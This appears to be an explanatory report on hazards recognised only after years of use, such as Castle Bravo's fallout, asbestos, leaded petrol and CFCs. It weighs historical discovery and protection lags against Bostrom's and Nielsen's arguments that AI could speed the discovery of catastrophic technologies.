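# Hazards discovered late: historical base rates and what they imply for AI-enabled science

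## What it means for a hazard to be discovered late

A hazard is discovered late when people use a material, an invention or a scientific finding, often for years, before anyone sees that it could do major harm. One example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954, in which the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, attributes the error to the designers' assumption that only one of the device's two lithium isotopes would react.

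Fallout from the Castle Bravo test came down on inhabited atolls within hours. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) reports that over 230 people were evacuated, including 28 American military personnel. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, counts about 665 islanders who received excessive doses of radiation. Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), a talk on the risks of transformative technology, treats the test as the model for a family of cases. Asbestos, the insecticide DDT, leaded petrol and CFC gases all came from people who meant to help. In each case, according to Nielsen, a dangerous capability existed in nature and people understood it too late.

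According to the official history, Los Alamos had calculated an upper limit for the yield at the request of the task force's scientists and sent it to them by radiotelegram on 18 February, eleven days before the test. The limit allowed for a yield as large as the one that occurred. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told the staff to plan aircraft distances and other safety measures for a yield above 15 megatons, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths. They also argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the design yield, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud depend only weakly on yield. A 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud not much smaller.

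Bravo involved two hazards with different histories, though most retellings treat them as one. The designers were wrong about how the isotope would behave. They knew about fallout in general but misjudged it in this case.

### The terms

The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional body, defines a hazard in its glossary as a source of risk whose potential consequences relate to harm. Its examples include explosions, toxic materials, pathogens and information. A *latent hazard* is a capacity for major harm that exists in a material, a system or a body of knowledge but that nobody has recognised. For example, the lithium isotope already had the properties in February 1954 that the designers learned about in March.

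A hazard is latent only while no one at all has credibly recognised it. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, sorts extreme surprises into events that no one had conceived of, events that others knew about but the people surprised did not, and events that people had considered and dismissed as too improbable. The Bravo designers had considered the isotope and dismissed it. The crew of the *Fukuryu Maru*, a Japanese fishing boat, were surprised by a test that an entire task force was preparing. Their boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area and had no warning, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Once a manufacturer or a government knows about a hazard and keeps quiet, the hazard is concealed rather than latent, and disclosure will do more good than research.

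The *finder* is the person or group that first recognises the hazard: a user, the maker, an outside researcher, a state or an attacker. Bravo's makers found the error in the yield because they had surrounded the device with instruments. The public learned of the fallout from Japanese doctors and journalists, after the *Fukuryu Maru* reached port on 14 March with 23 contaminated men aboard. Who the finder is matters a good deal, because a maker may have reasons to stay silent, a victim rarely has the means to prove anything, and an attacker will say nothing until the harm is done.

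Every case has two intervals. The *discovery lag* runs from first wide use or publication to the first credible recognition of the hazard. The *protection lag* runs from recognition until a working remedy is widely in place. After the *Fukuryu Maru* incident, the US military enlarged the danger zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, which kept ships away but did not reduce the fallout. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which barred its parties from testing in the atmosphere, came in 1963. Counting from the Bravo test in 1954, and taking the treaty as the remedy, the protection lag was nine years, even though no government disputed that the hazard existed.

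A *base rate* is how often something has happened among comparable cases, used as a starting estimate for the next one. The Society for Risk Analysis defines a frequentist probability as the fraction of times an event would occur if the same situation were repeated forever. No one can observe that fraction, so people use the base rate to estimate it. The comparable cases are the *reference class*. The *denominator* is the number of items that could have proved hazardous, including those that did not.

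Bravo shows how much the estimated rate depends on these choices. If it was the only dangerous surprise among the six detonations in the Castle series, the rate is one in six. If the reference class is instead the 67 nuclear weapons that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands, the same event gives a rate of one in 67, or about 1.5 per cent. Neither rate is usable until someone has checked the other tests for surprises. The Castle series had at least one other, when the third shot, Koon, fizzled. Rates are even harder to estimate for materials or scientific findings, because there is no agreed list of everything that people have made or published.

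Knowledge or tools are *dual use* if they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nielsen holds that any sufficiently deep understanding of reality is dual use, because whoever learns to control a system well enough to improve an outcome can usually use the same control to worsen it. Nielsen gives the example of quantum mechanics, which helped to produce modern materials science, semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also underpinned nuclear weapons. This is persuasive as a claim about what is possible, but a general argument cannot establish how often discoveries add a serious means of harm, how hard those means are to use, or whether the same understanding also supplies a defence.

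### Accident and intent

The people of Rongelap were irradiated by accident, although the device belonged to a weapons programme, so the harm belongs with asbestos and leaded petrol rather than with sabotage. Risk analysts often use "safety" for unintended events and "security" for cases where an intelligent actor means to cause harm, a usage that the Society for Risk Analysis records.

A material that injures people by accident produces more evidence as its use spreads, because more people are exposed and injured, until there are enough cases for a physician or statistician to notice. A weakness that does harm only when somebody exploits it may produce no evidence until then, however widely the system is used. Twenty years of wide use without reported harm is therefore decent evidence that a material is not acutely poisonous, but much weaker evidence that a computer system is secure.

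A warning about a toxic dust helps the people who breathe it and is of almost no use to anyone else, but a warning about an exploitable weakness informs both defenders and attackers, and its net effect depends on which of them can act sooner. The concept of an *attack surface* is useful for hazards of this second kind. The computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The term can also be applied to a whole society, whose attack surface is all the points at which someone can deliberately harm it. Finding a new way to do harm enlarges the known part of that surface even if nothing in the physical world has changed.

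Some hazards can arise either by accident or through deliberate use. Fallout from the Bravo test reached Rongelap by accident. Within a few years, as Wellerstein describes, planners and the press were laying Bravo's fallout contours over maps of the American east coast to show what a deliberate attack would do.

### Nature and made things

People cannot change how a lithium isotope behaves; once they learn of it, they can only adapt. Everything that protected the Marshall Islanders and the fishermen after Bravo was an adaptation of this kind: wider exclusion zones, evacuation, and eventually an agreement to stop testing in the open air. The same is true of a mineral's toxicity or a gas's effect on the ozone layer. Societies can withdraw or replace the substance, but its properties remain, and so does the knowledge of them.

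Unlike a natural hazard, a flaw in something people made can be eliminated. If a programmer leaves an error in software, another programmer can fix it, and the hazard is gone once everyone has installed the corrected version. Installing it everywhere may take years, so software has protection lags too.

People cannot change mathematics any more than they can change nature, but they can change the systems they build on it. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It traced them to the underlying mathematics, where they had always existed, and backed a move to other standards. Engineers cannot undo a proof that a problem is easier than people thought, but they can stop relying on the problem being hard. The practical test for any case is therefore whether the remedy is repair, replacement or avoidance. Repair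 tends to be easiest. Replacement and avoidance require many people to change what they do, which is usually what takes years.

### New hazards and wider access

Making a known dangerous substance easier to produce may add more risk than discovering that a substance is dangerous, even though only the discovery adds to human knowledge. Discussions of AI and science often confuse the two, partly because a single system might do both.

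OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which set out how the company would respond to dangerous capabilities in its models, roughly distinguishes wider access to known threats from new kinds of threat. A capability it rates High significantly increases existing risks; in biology and chemistry, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A capability it rates Critical carries a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The ratings don't follow the distinction exactly, because in biology a model could also reach Critical by carrying out the work on an already regulated threat without human intervention, which is a matter of access. The wording is also dated, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

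*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, applies a similar division to AI tools. According to the survey, general language models mainly lower the barrier of knowledge, while specialised tools for biological design could let people do things that no one could do before. That was a reasonable reading of the systems of 2025. As general models do more original research, the division will probably fit uses of AI better than it fits products.

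Only the discovery of hazards bears directly on the historical base rate. A study in which a chatbot helps beginners with textbook material is evidence about access, and should not be counted as the discovery of a latent hazard. It is just as common to make the reverse mistake and treat a discovery as evidence of wider access. A newly recognised danger that only a wealthy state could exploit may change very little for anyone else, at least until the cost falls.

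### When the clock starts

The length of a discovery lag depends on the starting date. Suppose a chemist first made a compound in 1870, a journal article described its usefulness in 1930, factories sold it by the ton from 1945, and a physician showed in 1960 that it caused disease. The lag is 90 years from first synthesis, 30 from first publication, or 15 from the start of mass use. All three figures are correct, so a writer can choose the one that makes scientists seem slow or quick to recognize hazards.

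The end of the interval, when the hazard is recognised, is just as hard to date, as fallout again shows. American scientists measured the plume from the first nuclear test in 1945, and Wellerstein notes that they traced its long-range spread in some detail. From 1951 they mapped downwind plumes for many tests in Nevada. Yet for tests in the Marshall Islands before Bravo in 1954, they generally mapped only the upwind side. Most of the fallout from the 10.4-megaton Ivy Mike test of 1952 went north over open sea, but they charted the small part that went south. 1945, 1951 and 1954 are all defensible dates for when they recognised the hazard, depending on whether recognition means knowing that fallout exists, tracking where it goes, or understanding what a multi-megaton explosion would do to people a hundred miles away.

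From here on, this report measures the delay in discovering a hazard from first wide use for materials, medicines and other products. For software, that means the release of the version that carried the flaw. For a scientific finding whose danger lies in the knowledge itself, the delay starts at first publication. First synthesis does not count, because a compound in one laboratory exposes almost nobody and gives people little chance to notice harm. The delay ends at the earliest credible recognition of the hazard that documents or published evidence can establish, even if that recognition was private at the time or the authorities ignored it. Where the dates are seriously disputed, a range reflects the evidence better than a single figure.

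This choice has drawbacks. It gives shorter lags than counting from first synthesis would, and it is of little use for studying dangers that someone caught before wide use began. Bravo also fits it badly, and shows that a hazard with a short lag can still do serious harm. The device had no history of use, and its makers learned of their error the first time they set it off, so the discovery lag for the isotope is effectively zero. The discovery was late only relative to the decision to detonate.

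### Why the question is pressing

AI may shorten discovery lags much faster than it shortens protection lags. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the individual steps. Nielsen expects that AI far beyond human ability could uncover unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while defences that need society-wide coordination would still be limited by how fast institutions act.

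The historical evidence on what such a search might turn up is uneven. Case histories of ordinary materials and scientific findings show in detail who noticed a danger and when, but they do not show how many materials or findings there were in total, so they cannot give a rate. Records of medicines and software flaws come closer to a proper count. The evidence on AI itself consists of old flaws that AI systems have already found and experiments in chemistry and biology. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is an argument from principle that does not depend on such counts. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the way the world governs itself changes greatly.

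## The argument that dangerous knowledge remains to be found

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "Technology" here includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck rather than care, and adds that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

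Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield "a set of capabilities" that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", except in a civilisation that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold well short of extinction because he was asking what could justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance, and a lesser catastrophe might be enough.

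The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot police well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns. Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where they think their security is at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

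Under the hypothesis, a civilisation could therefore still avoid doom by changing one of these conditions, and developing an affordable protection against a vulnerability would remove it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Types of vulnerability

In what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that devastation is extremely likely because of the "apocalyptic residual", the actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still fit this description. Most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but if the same effort produced something that could kill billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to cause the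 devastation.

Type-2 vulnerabilities come from incentives that ordinary people would act on. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have reason to do it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which whoever struck first was safe from retaliation. In Type 2b, many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. This would happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and the world faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3.

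Type 0 is accidental devastation, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and discovering the technology leads to disaster by default. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that physicists made their mistake about Castle Bravo rather than about atmospheric ignition. A wartime bomb that ignited the atmosphere would be an imperfect example of Type 0, because fear of a German bomb might have led the Americans to accept a known 1 per cent risk. In a true Type-0 case, people would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they had misjudged the danger.

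These types differ in how closely they relate to late discovery. A Type-0 vulnerability is a latent hazard in the strict sense. CFCs and leaded petrol resemble a small-scale Type 2b, except that most users did not know at first that they were doing harm. A Type-1 vulnerability begins when someone finds the easy method, which may be long before anyone uses it. Type 2a often involves weapons that governments already understand well, so the history of late discoveries is a poor guide to it.

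### Easy nukes

Bostrom shows what a black ball might be like by altering the history of nuclear physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, it then turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality this is impossible, because a bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material that is very hard to produce.

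In the imagined history, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, which would spread the secret. A government that believed the warning could ban nuclear physics, but the ban would lead the dismissed physicists to guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Confiscating the materials would become politically possible only after several cities had been destroyed. Bostrom expects that, among billions of people, hundreds would each destroy at least one city, out of hatred, delusion, greed or a wish to see what would happen.

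In this case, the real world was protected by a fact of physics that nobody chose and that Szilard could not have known on that walk. The thought experiment is useful for showing this, but it is not evidence that the urn contains such a ball. Bostrom also built the case so that almost every defence fails, because the materials are everywhere, rediscovery is quick and the harm is immediate. A real hazard might lack any of these features.

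### Nielsen's argument from deep understanding

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines a *recipe for ruin* as a cheap and simple procedure that a person or small group of ordinary education and means could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. The idea is narrower than Bostrom's, since it corresponds to his Type 1 and leaves out most of the rest. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) uses a different threshold and asks about technologies that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people. Nielsen thinks that people will probably discover recipes for ruin one day if discovery continues under present institutions, and that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would hasten their discovery.

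The argument begins with the premise that deep understanding is inherently dual use. The usual reason given is that control over a system works in both directions. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, Nielsen concedes that this reason does not directly fit nuclear weapons, which depend on an abrupt transition to a runaway chain reaction. Nielsen instead makes the broader claim that fundamental understanding comes before all its applications, good and bad, and that there is no reason in advance to expect more of one than the other. Nielsen quotes a similar point from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

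Dual-use knowledge does not necessarily become a recipe for ruin, though. Nuclear weapons have existed for eight decades, for example, and only nine states have them. Nielsen accepts that the balance of good and harm is an empirical question about our particular universe.

Nielsen's next premise is that the threats known so far are those found by "a very slow-moving species", so the present list should not reassure anyone. *A toy model for technological existential risk* reaches the related result that, if invention is like drawing from Bostrom's urn, the fact that we have not yet drawn a devastating technology gives little reason to expect that we never will. According to an older, more reassuring argument, if some ruinous process were easy to start, it would have started naturally by now and we would not exist. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, grants this some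 force but points out that natural processes try arrangements of molecules at random. Billions of years are enough to try only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, whereas someone who understands the system can look where trouble is likely.

Nielsen also uses the atomic bomb to show how implausible a real danger can seem in advance. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. But Teller, who worked on the same programme, made the opposite mistake when he worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Experts make both kinds of mistake, and a few anecdotes cannot show which is more common.

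Searching for hazards by analysis is slower than finding them through exposure, because billions of people handle manufactured materials every day. Nielsen's premise is therefore much stronger for dangers that require someone to deliberately arrange things in an unusual way than for those that ordinary use would reveal.

The last premise is that a faster searcher will find more hazards. Sceptics reply that science is often limited by things other than intelligence. Nielsen agrees that it depends on observations, which sometimes take a long time, but expects ASI to remove many of today's bottlenecks and new ones to replace them. A harder problem for the premise is that faster research could find more hazards per year without finding more per discovery. If research ran ten times faster and nothing else changed, protective discoveries would also arrive ten times faster, and the danger would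 depend on how quickly people could put them to use.

Nielsen also observes that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long anyone searches, because there are far too many. A faster search therefore doesn't just reach the same discoveries sooner, since what it finds depends on where people direct it. This makes finding a recipe for ruin less inevitable than the urn metaphor implies, and makes decisions about what to study more important.

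### Missing examples

This argument is hard to test against more cases because people may choose not to publish the details. Nielsen's January 2026 talk included a section on specific pandemic agents which, like Castle Bravo, served as an example of people discovering destructive capabilities by accident. Although everything in the section was already public, Nielsen cut it from the essay published in February, seeing no good reason to collect such details in public. Nielsen also noted that critics can call a discussion of risk vague if it omits details and irresponsible if it includes them.

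The 2024 essay gives further reasons why detailed arguments are scarce. If people can already describe a route to catastrophe, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so it is weak evidence about what superhuman intelligence would find. A convincing warning might also prevent the disaster it describes by changing what people do. Leaving out the examples was sensible, but the same reasons could be used to excuse the lack of detail in a weak argument. They also leave the published case dependent on one worked example, a few familiar hazards mentioned by name, such as asbestos, and readers' intuitions.

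Those intuitions seem to depend on people's training. Nielsen suggests that physicists, chemists and biologists readily believe more surprises remain to be found because they have often seen simple rules produce startling effects. Economists have less feel for this, although they understand scarcity better. Evidence that did not depend on a person's field would be better.

### A question of degree

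Nielsen has come to think that the right question is how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. The 2023 notes proposed the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rough opposite to the claim that the world is vulnerable. It holds that, even in the semi-anarchic condition, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Most serious positions lie somewhere between the two. The 2026 essay treats vulnerability as a matter of degree that changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In Nielsen's judgement, biological engineering now puts world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost.

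Whether a recipe is dangerous also depends on the environment and on what else people have invented. A pathogen that would be deadly in one population may do nothing in another that is already immune. Intercontinental missiles would have been less dangerous if someone had built an effective shield first. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely difficult to defend against in any environment, regardless of what else people had invented. Such a recipe would come close to Bostrom's black ball, but it is only one possibility among many.

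The new question is better because historical evidence is much easier to apply to a question of degree than to a yes-or-no claim about every technology that might ever exist. Nielsen does not say how to measure vulnerability, but the comparison of 1900, 1960 and 2026 suggests one way, by the fewest resources someone would need to do a given amount of harm.

### Whether inventions are random draws

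Bostrom's urn implies that inventors cannot see what they are about to draw. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks this may be adequate for a thought experiment but is too crude a model of the real world. Engineers develop technologies by testing and improving what they already have, and can usually explain each step. It should therefore be possible to map the space of technologies, much like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Ćirković also objects to Bostrom's appeal to luck, which is notoriously hard to prove.

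Bostrom does not treat the draws as wholly blind either. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he recommends slowing risky technologies relative to protective ones, which makes sense only if people can often tell them apart in advance, so the dispute is about how often they can. Ćirković considers the objection that the map would be too complex to draw, and responds with famous claims that something was impossible that proved wrong, such as Auguste Comte's view that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Ćirković admits that this does not show that the mapping problem is solvable. Late-discovered hazards are the hardest test for such a map, because people did not know about the side effect. For example, the designers of Castle Bravo knew about the lithium-7 in the bomb but wrongly assumed it was harmless.

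### Institutions, defences and protective knowledge

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people notice smaller problems before larger dangers arise and respond to them, as they did to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen acknowledges that for every asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. Nielsen gives no count of these innovations, although calculating a base rate for late-discovered hazards requires one as the denominator.

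Nielsen replies that responding to problems as they appear works only while capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and that there is no guarantee defence will be as cheap as attack. Defence can succeed against a cheap and universally available means of harm, as it has with fire, but it may be very expensive and take a long time to build. Societies changed buildings, materials, laws and emergency services rather than making matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, according to a figure Nielsen cites.

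Sceptics also say that hardly anyone wants to end the world. Nielsen replies that many people want power over others, which can lead them to seek dangerous capabilities, and that a few groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have tried to bring about an apocalypse. The fear is that AI would supply the competence such groups have mostly lacked. Ćirković adds that the apocalyptic residual can grow, because totalitarian regimes and ideologies may radicalise people into it. In that case, the surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy could enlarge the group it was meant to stop. This is plausible, but Ćirković builds the case around a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which doesn't show how often such radicalisation happens.

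The physicist David Deutsch, whom Walker interviewed in *Against Bayesianism*, raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people more resilient. Fundamental knowledge does this best, since it can protect against dangers nobody has thought of yet. Many earlier civilisations perished because they lacked a little more knowledge, such as of hygiene or irrigation, and none perished from having too much science. On this view, people should draw balls faster.

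Deutsch is right that the contents of the urn change as people learn, and Bostrom's account of vulnerabilities that close allows for this. Deutsch's historical argument is weaker, because no earlier civilisation had modern science and so none could have been destroyed by it. He also counts only societies destroyed by their own inventions. Bostrom notes that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest were something like a black ball for indigenous peoples in the Americas and Australia, and these inventions destroyed societies that had not made them. Discovering a protection is also different from having it in place. A vaccine that exists only in a laboratory protects almost nobody, and the protection lag may be long enough for the harm to come first.

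### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

Nielsen acknowledges that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies, in every combination and under any institutions that might accompany them. Inventing a cheap device that wiped everyone out would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. A catastrophe that met only Bostrom's lower threshold would leave survivors to study it, but that would still not settle whether the same thing would have happened under slightly different conditions.

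Survival is just as inconclusive, because a defender of the hypothesis can always say that the black ball is still in the urn, or that civilisation has "sufficiently" left the default condition. Bostrom doesn't define "sufficiently" precisely. The hypothesis is therefore a poor forecast, but it can still help people decide what to investigate, which is the main use Bostrom claims for it.

### What the argument needs from history

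The individual claims in Nielsen's argument are easier to test than the whole hypothesis. One concerns how often inventions and findings turned out to be seriously harmful, and whether that rate rose as research sped up. Asbestos, CFCs and DDT did great damage, but Nielsen ranks CFCs and DDT low in severity, well short of threatening civilisation. A rate for harms of that size cannot simply be extended to harms a thousand times larger. Deutsch rejects base rates for existential risks except where a good explanation supports them, as it does for asteroids from the asteroid belt. That is too strict for more ordinary hazards, but a count of past cases is still only as reliable as the reasons for thinking the next case will resemble them.

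How much greater intelligence could have shortened the delay in discovering a hazard depends on what caused the delay. If the evidence sat in published papers for twenty years before anyone put it together, a faster reader could have saved most of that time. But greater intelligence alone might have saved very little where doctors had to wait twenty years for exposed workers to fall ill.

Who found a hazard is a clue to which of these happened. Hazards that victims and their doctors discovered mostly came to light through harm, and the main way to find them sooner would have been to watch exposed people more closely. Hazards that researchers worked out in advance are better evidence of what a faster searcher could do. If an attacker found a hazard and kept quiet, the known date of recognition could be months or years late.

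## Ordinary materials whose harm was recognised after years of use

Asbestos, leaded petrol, CFC gases and ammonium nitrate fertiliser all went into mass use because they solved practical problems, and all did serious harm. The first warning about leaded petrol came before it went on sale, while the first warning about CFCs came after more than forty years of use. The table lists the discovery lag and the protection lag for each material.

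| Material | First wide use | First credible warning | Accepted proof | Remedy | Finder | Discovery lag | Protection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (lung scarring) | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | UK ban, 1999 | Factory inspector | 19 years | 101 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1979 | US road ban, 1996; last country, 2021 | Government chemist | None | 74 years (US); 99 years (world) |
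| CFCs | 1931 | 1974 | 1988 | Phase-out in rich countries, 1996; elsewhere, 2010 | University chemists | 43 years | 22 years; 36 years |
| Ammonium nitrate fertiliser | About 1919 | 1921 | 1921 | US storage rules, 1971; still incomplete worldwide | Makers and carriers, through explosions | About 2 years | 50 years (US) |

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and acid. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the modern industry from 1879, when mining began at Thetford in Canada. Within twenty years manufacturers had developed over 100 asbestos products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was harmful wherever it hung in the air in quantity. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles.

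A year later the London physician Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for about 14 years. The man said that ten people worked in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked the man's claim, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. The same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

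Proof that asbestos harmed workers came from a survey of 363 British workers by Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, published in 1930. He found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those employed for 20 years or more and in nobody employed for less than four years. The true rates were probably higher, because he examined only current workers and so missed those who had left because they were ill. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions by 1968.

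Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, considers the 1898 date for asbestos a product of hindsight. The early references were short and scattered. One took up fewer than six lines of a 536-page annual report, and an 891-page book on dangerous trades from 1902 mentioned asbestos once. The industry was small, the disease was slow and easily confused with tuberculosis, and inspectors lost sight of workers who fell ill. Bartrip sees no compelling evidence until the late 1920s, and considers the regulation that followed quick.

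Britain banned asbestos 120 years after it came into wide use. If the hazard was recognised in 1898, recognition took 19 years and the ban another 101; if it was recognised in 1930, the lags were 51 and 69 years. The dispute is about how much of the delay was due to ignorance. Bartrip is right that a few lines in an inspector's report were not proof, but Deane had already said that proof would require reliable comparative statistics of deaths, and that inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to gather them. Gee and Greenberg think that long-term surveys were possible when the first warnings appeared.

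Asbestos also causes cancer, but this took longer to recognise. Reports linking it to lung cancer appeared in American, German and British medical journals in the 1930s and 1940s, and the German authorities accepted in 1938 that the link was causal. In Britain, three in-house investigations at the manufacturer Turner Brothers found no link, though the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". The firm then asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to investigate. He found ten times the expected risk among workers exposed for 20 years or more, and published in 1955 despite the directors' attempts to suppress the result. By then smoking was obscuring the link. Later studies found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

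Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, so few cases can have existed before about 1920. In 1955 a South African doctor, Sleggs, noticed a cluster of these rare tumours near the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They traced earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases, including people who had played on waste dumps as children, and published their findings in 1960.

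A London hospital had collected relevant pathology records since 1917. In 1965, Newhouse and Thompson studied 76 mesothelioma cases from these records and found that over half the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the rest had lived within half a mile of a single asbestos factory. Part of the delay in recognising the hazard was unavoidable because mesothelioma develops slowly, and the rest was the time it took for someone to examine the records.

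Asbestos is still used despite Europe's bans. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Asbestos* (2026) estimates that the world consumed 930,000 tons in 2025, nearly 55 per cent less than in 2000, with continuing demand for building materials in Asia. The United States did not adopt a rule that will effectively prohibit all uses until March 2024, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Asbestos* (2025).

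### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors led by Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned colleagues that exhaust could leave lead dust along busy roads. Leaded petrol first went on sale in Ohio in February 1923.

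In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the petrol additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The makers suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. In 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it said that longer experience might reveal slow damage and asked for further research. For decades afterwards, an industry-funded laboratory did much of that research.

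The next important warning about lead came from an outsider, Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth. He kept finding lead contamination in samples and argued in 1965 that people carried far more lead than was natural. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

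Clark's warning came before wide use, so the discovery lag is zero under this report's rule. That is a little harsh on the people of the 1920s, who knew that lead was poisonous and would be in the exhaust, but not how small a dose could harm a child. Measuring that would have taken some years even with a serious effort, but it did not need to take until 1979, and the 1926 committee had asked for the work.

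### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to develop CFCs, which came into commercial use in the early 1930s as non-flammable, non-toxic refrigerants. Aerosol cans greatly increased their use after the Second World War. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and judged that they presented no conceivable hazard.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, asked where chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would end up. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light releases their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland published this argument in 1974, before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. Users could not have noticed the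 hazard, because the gases were safe to handle and the harm happened miles overhead.

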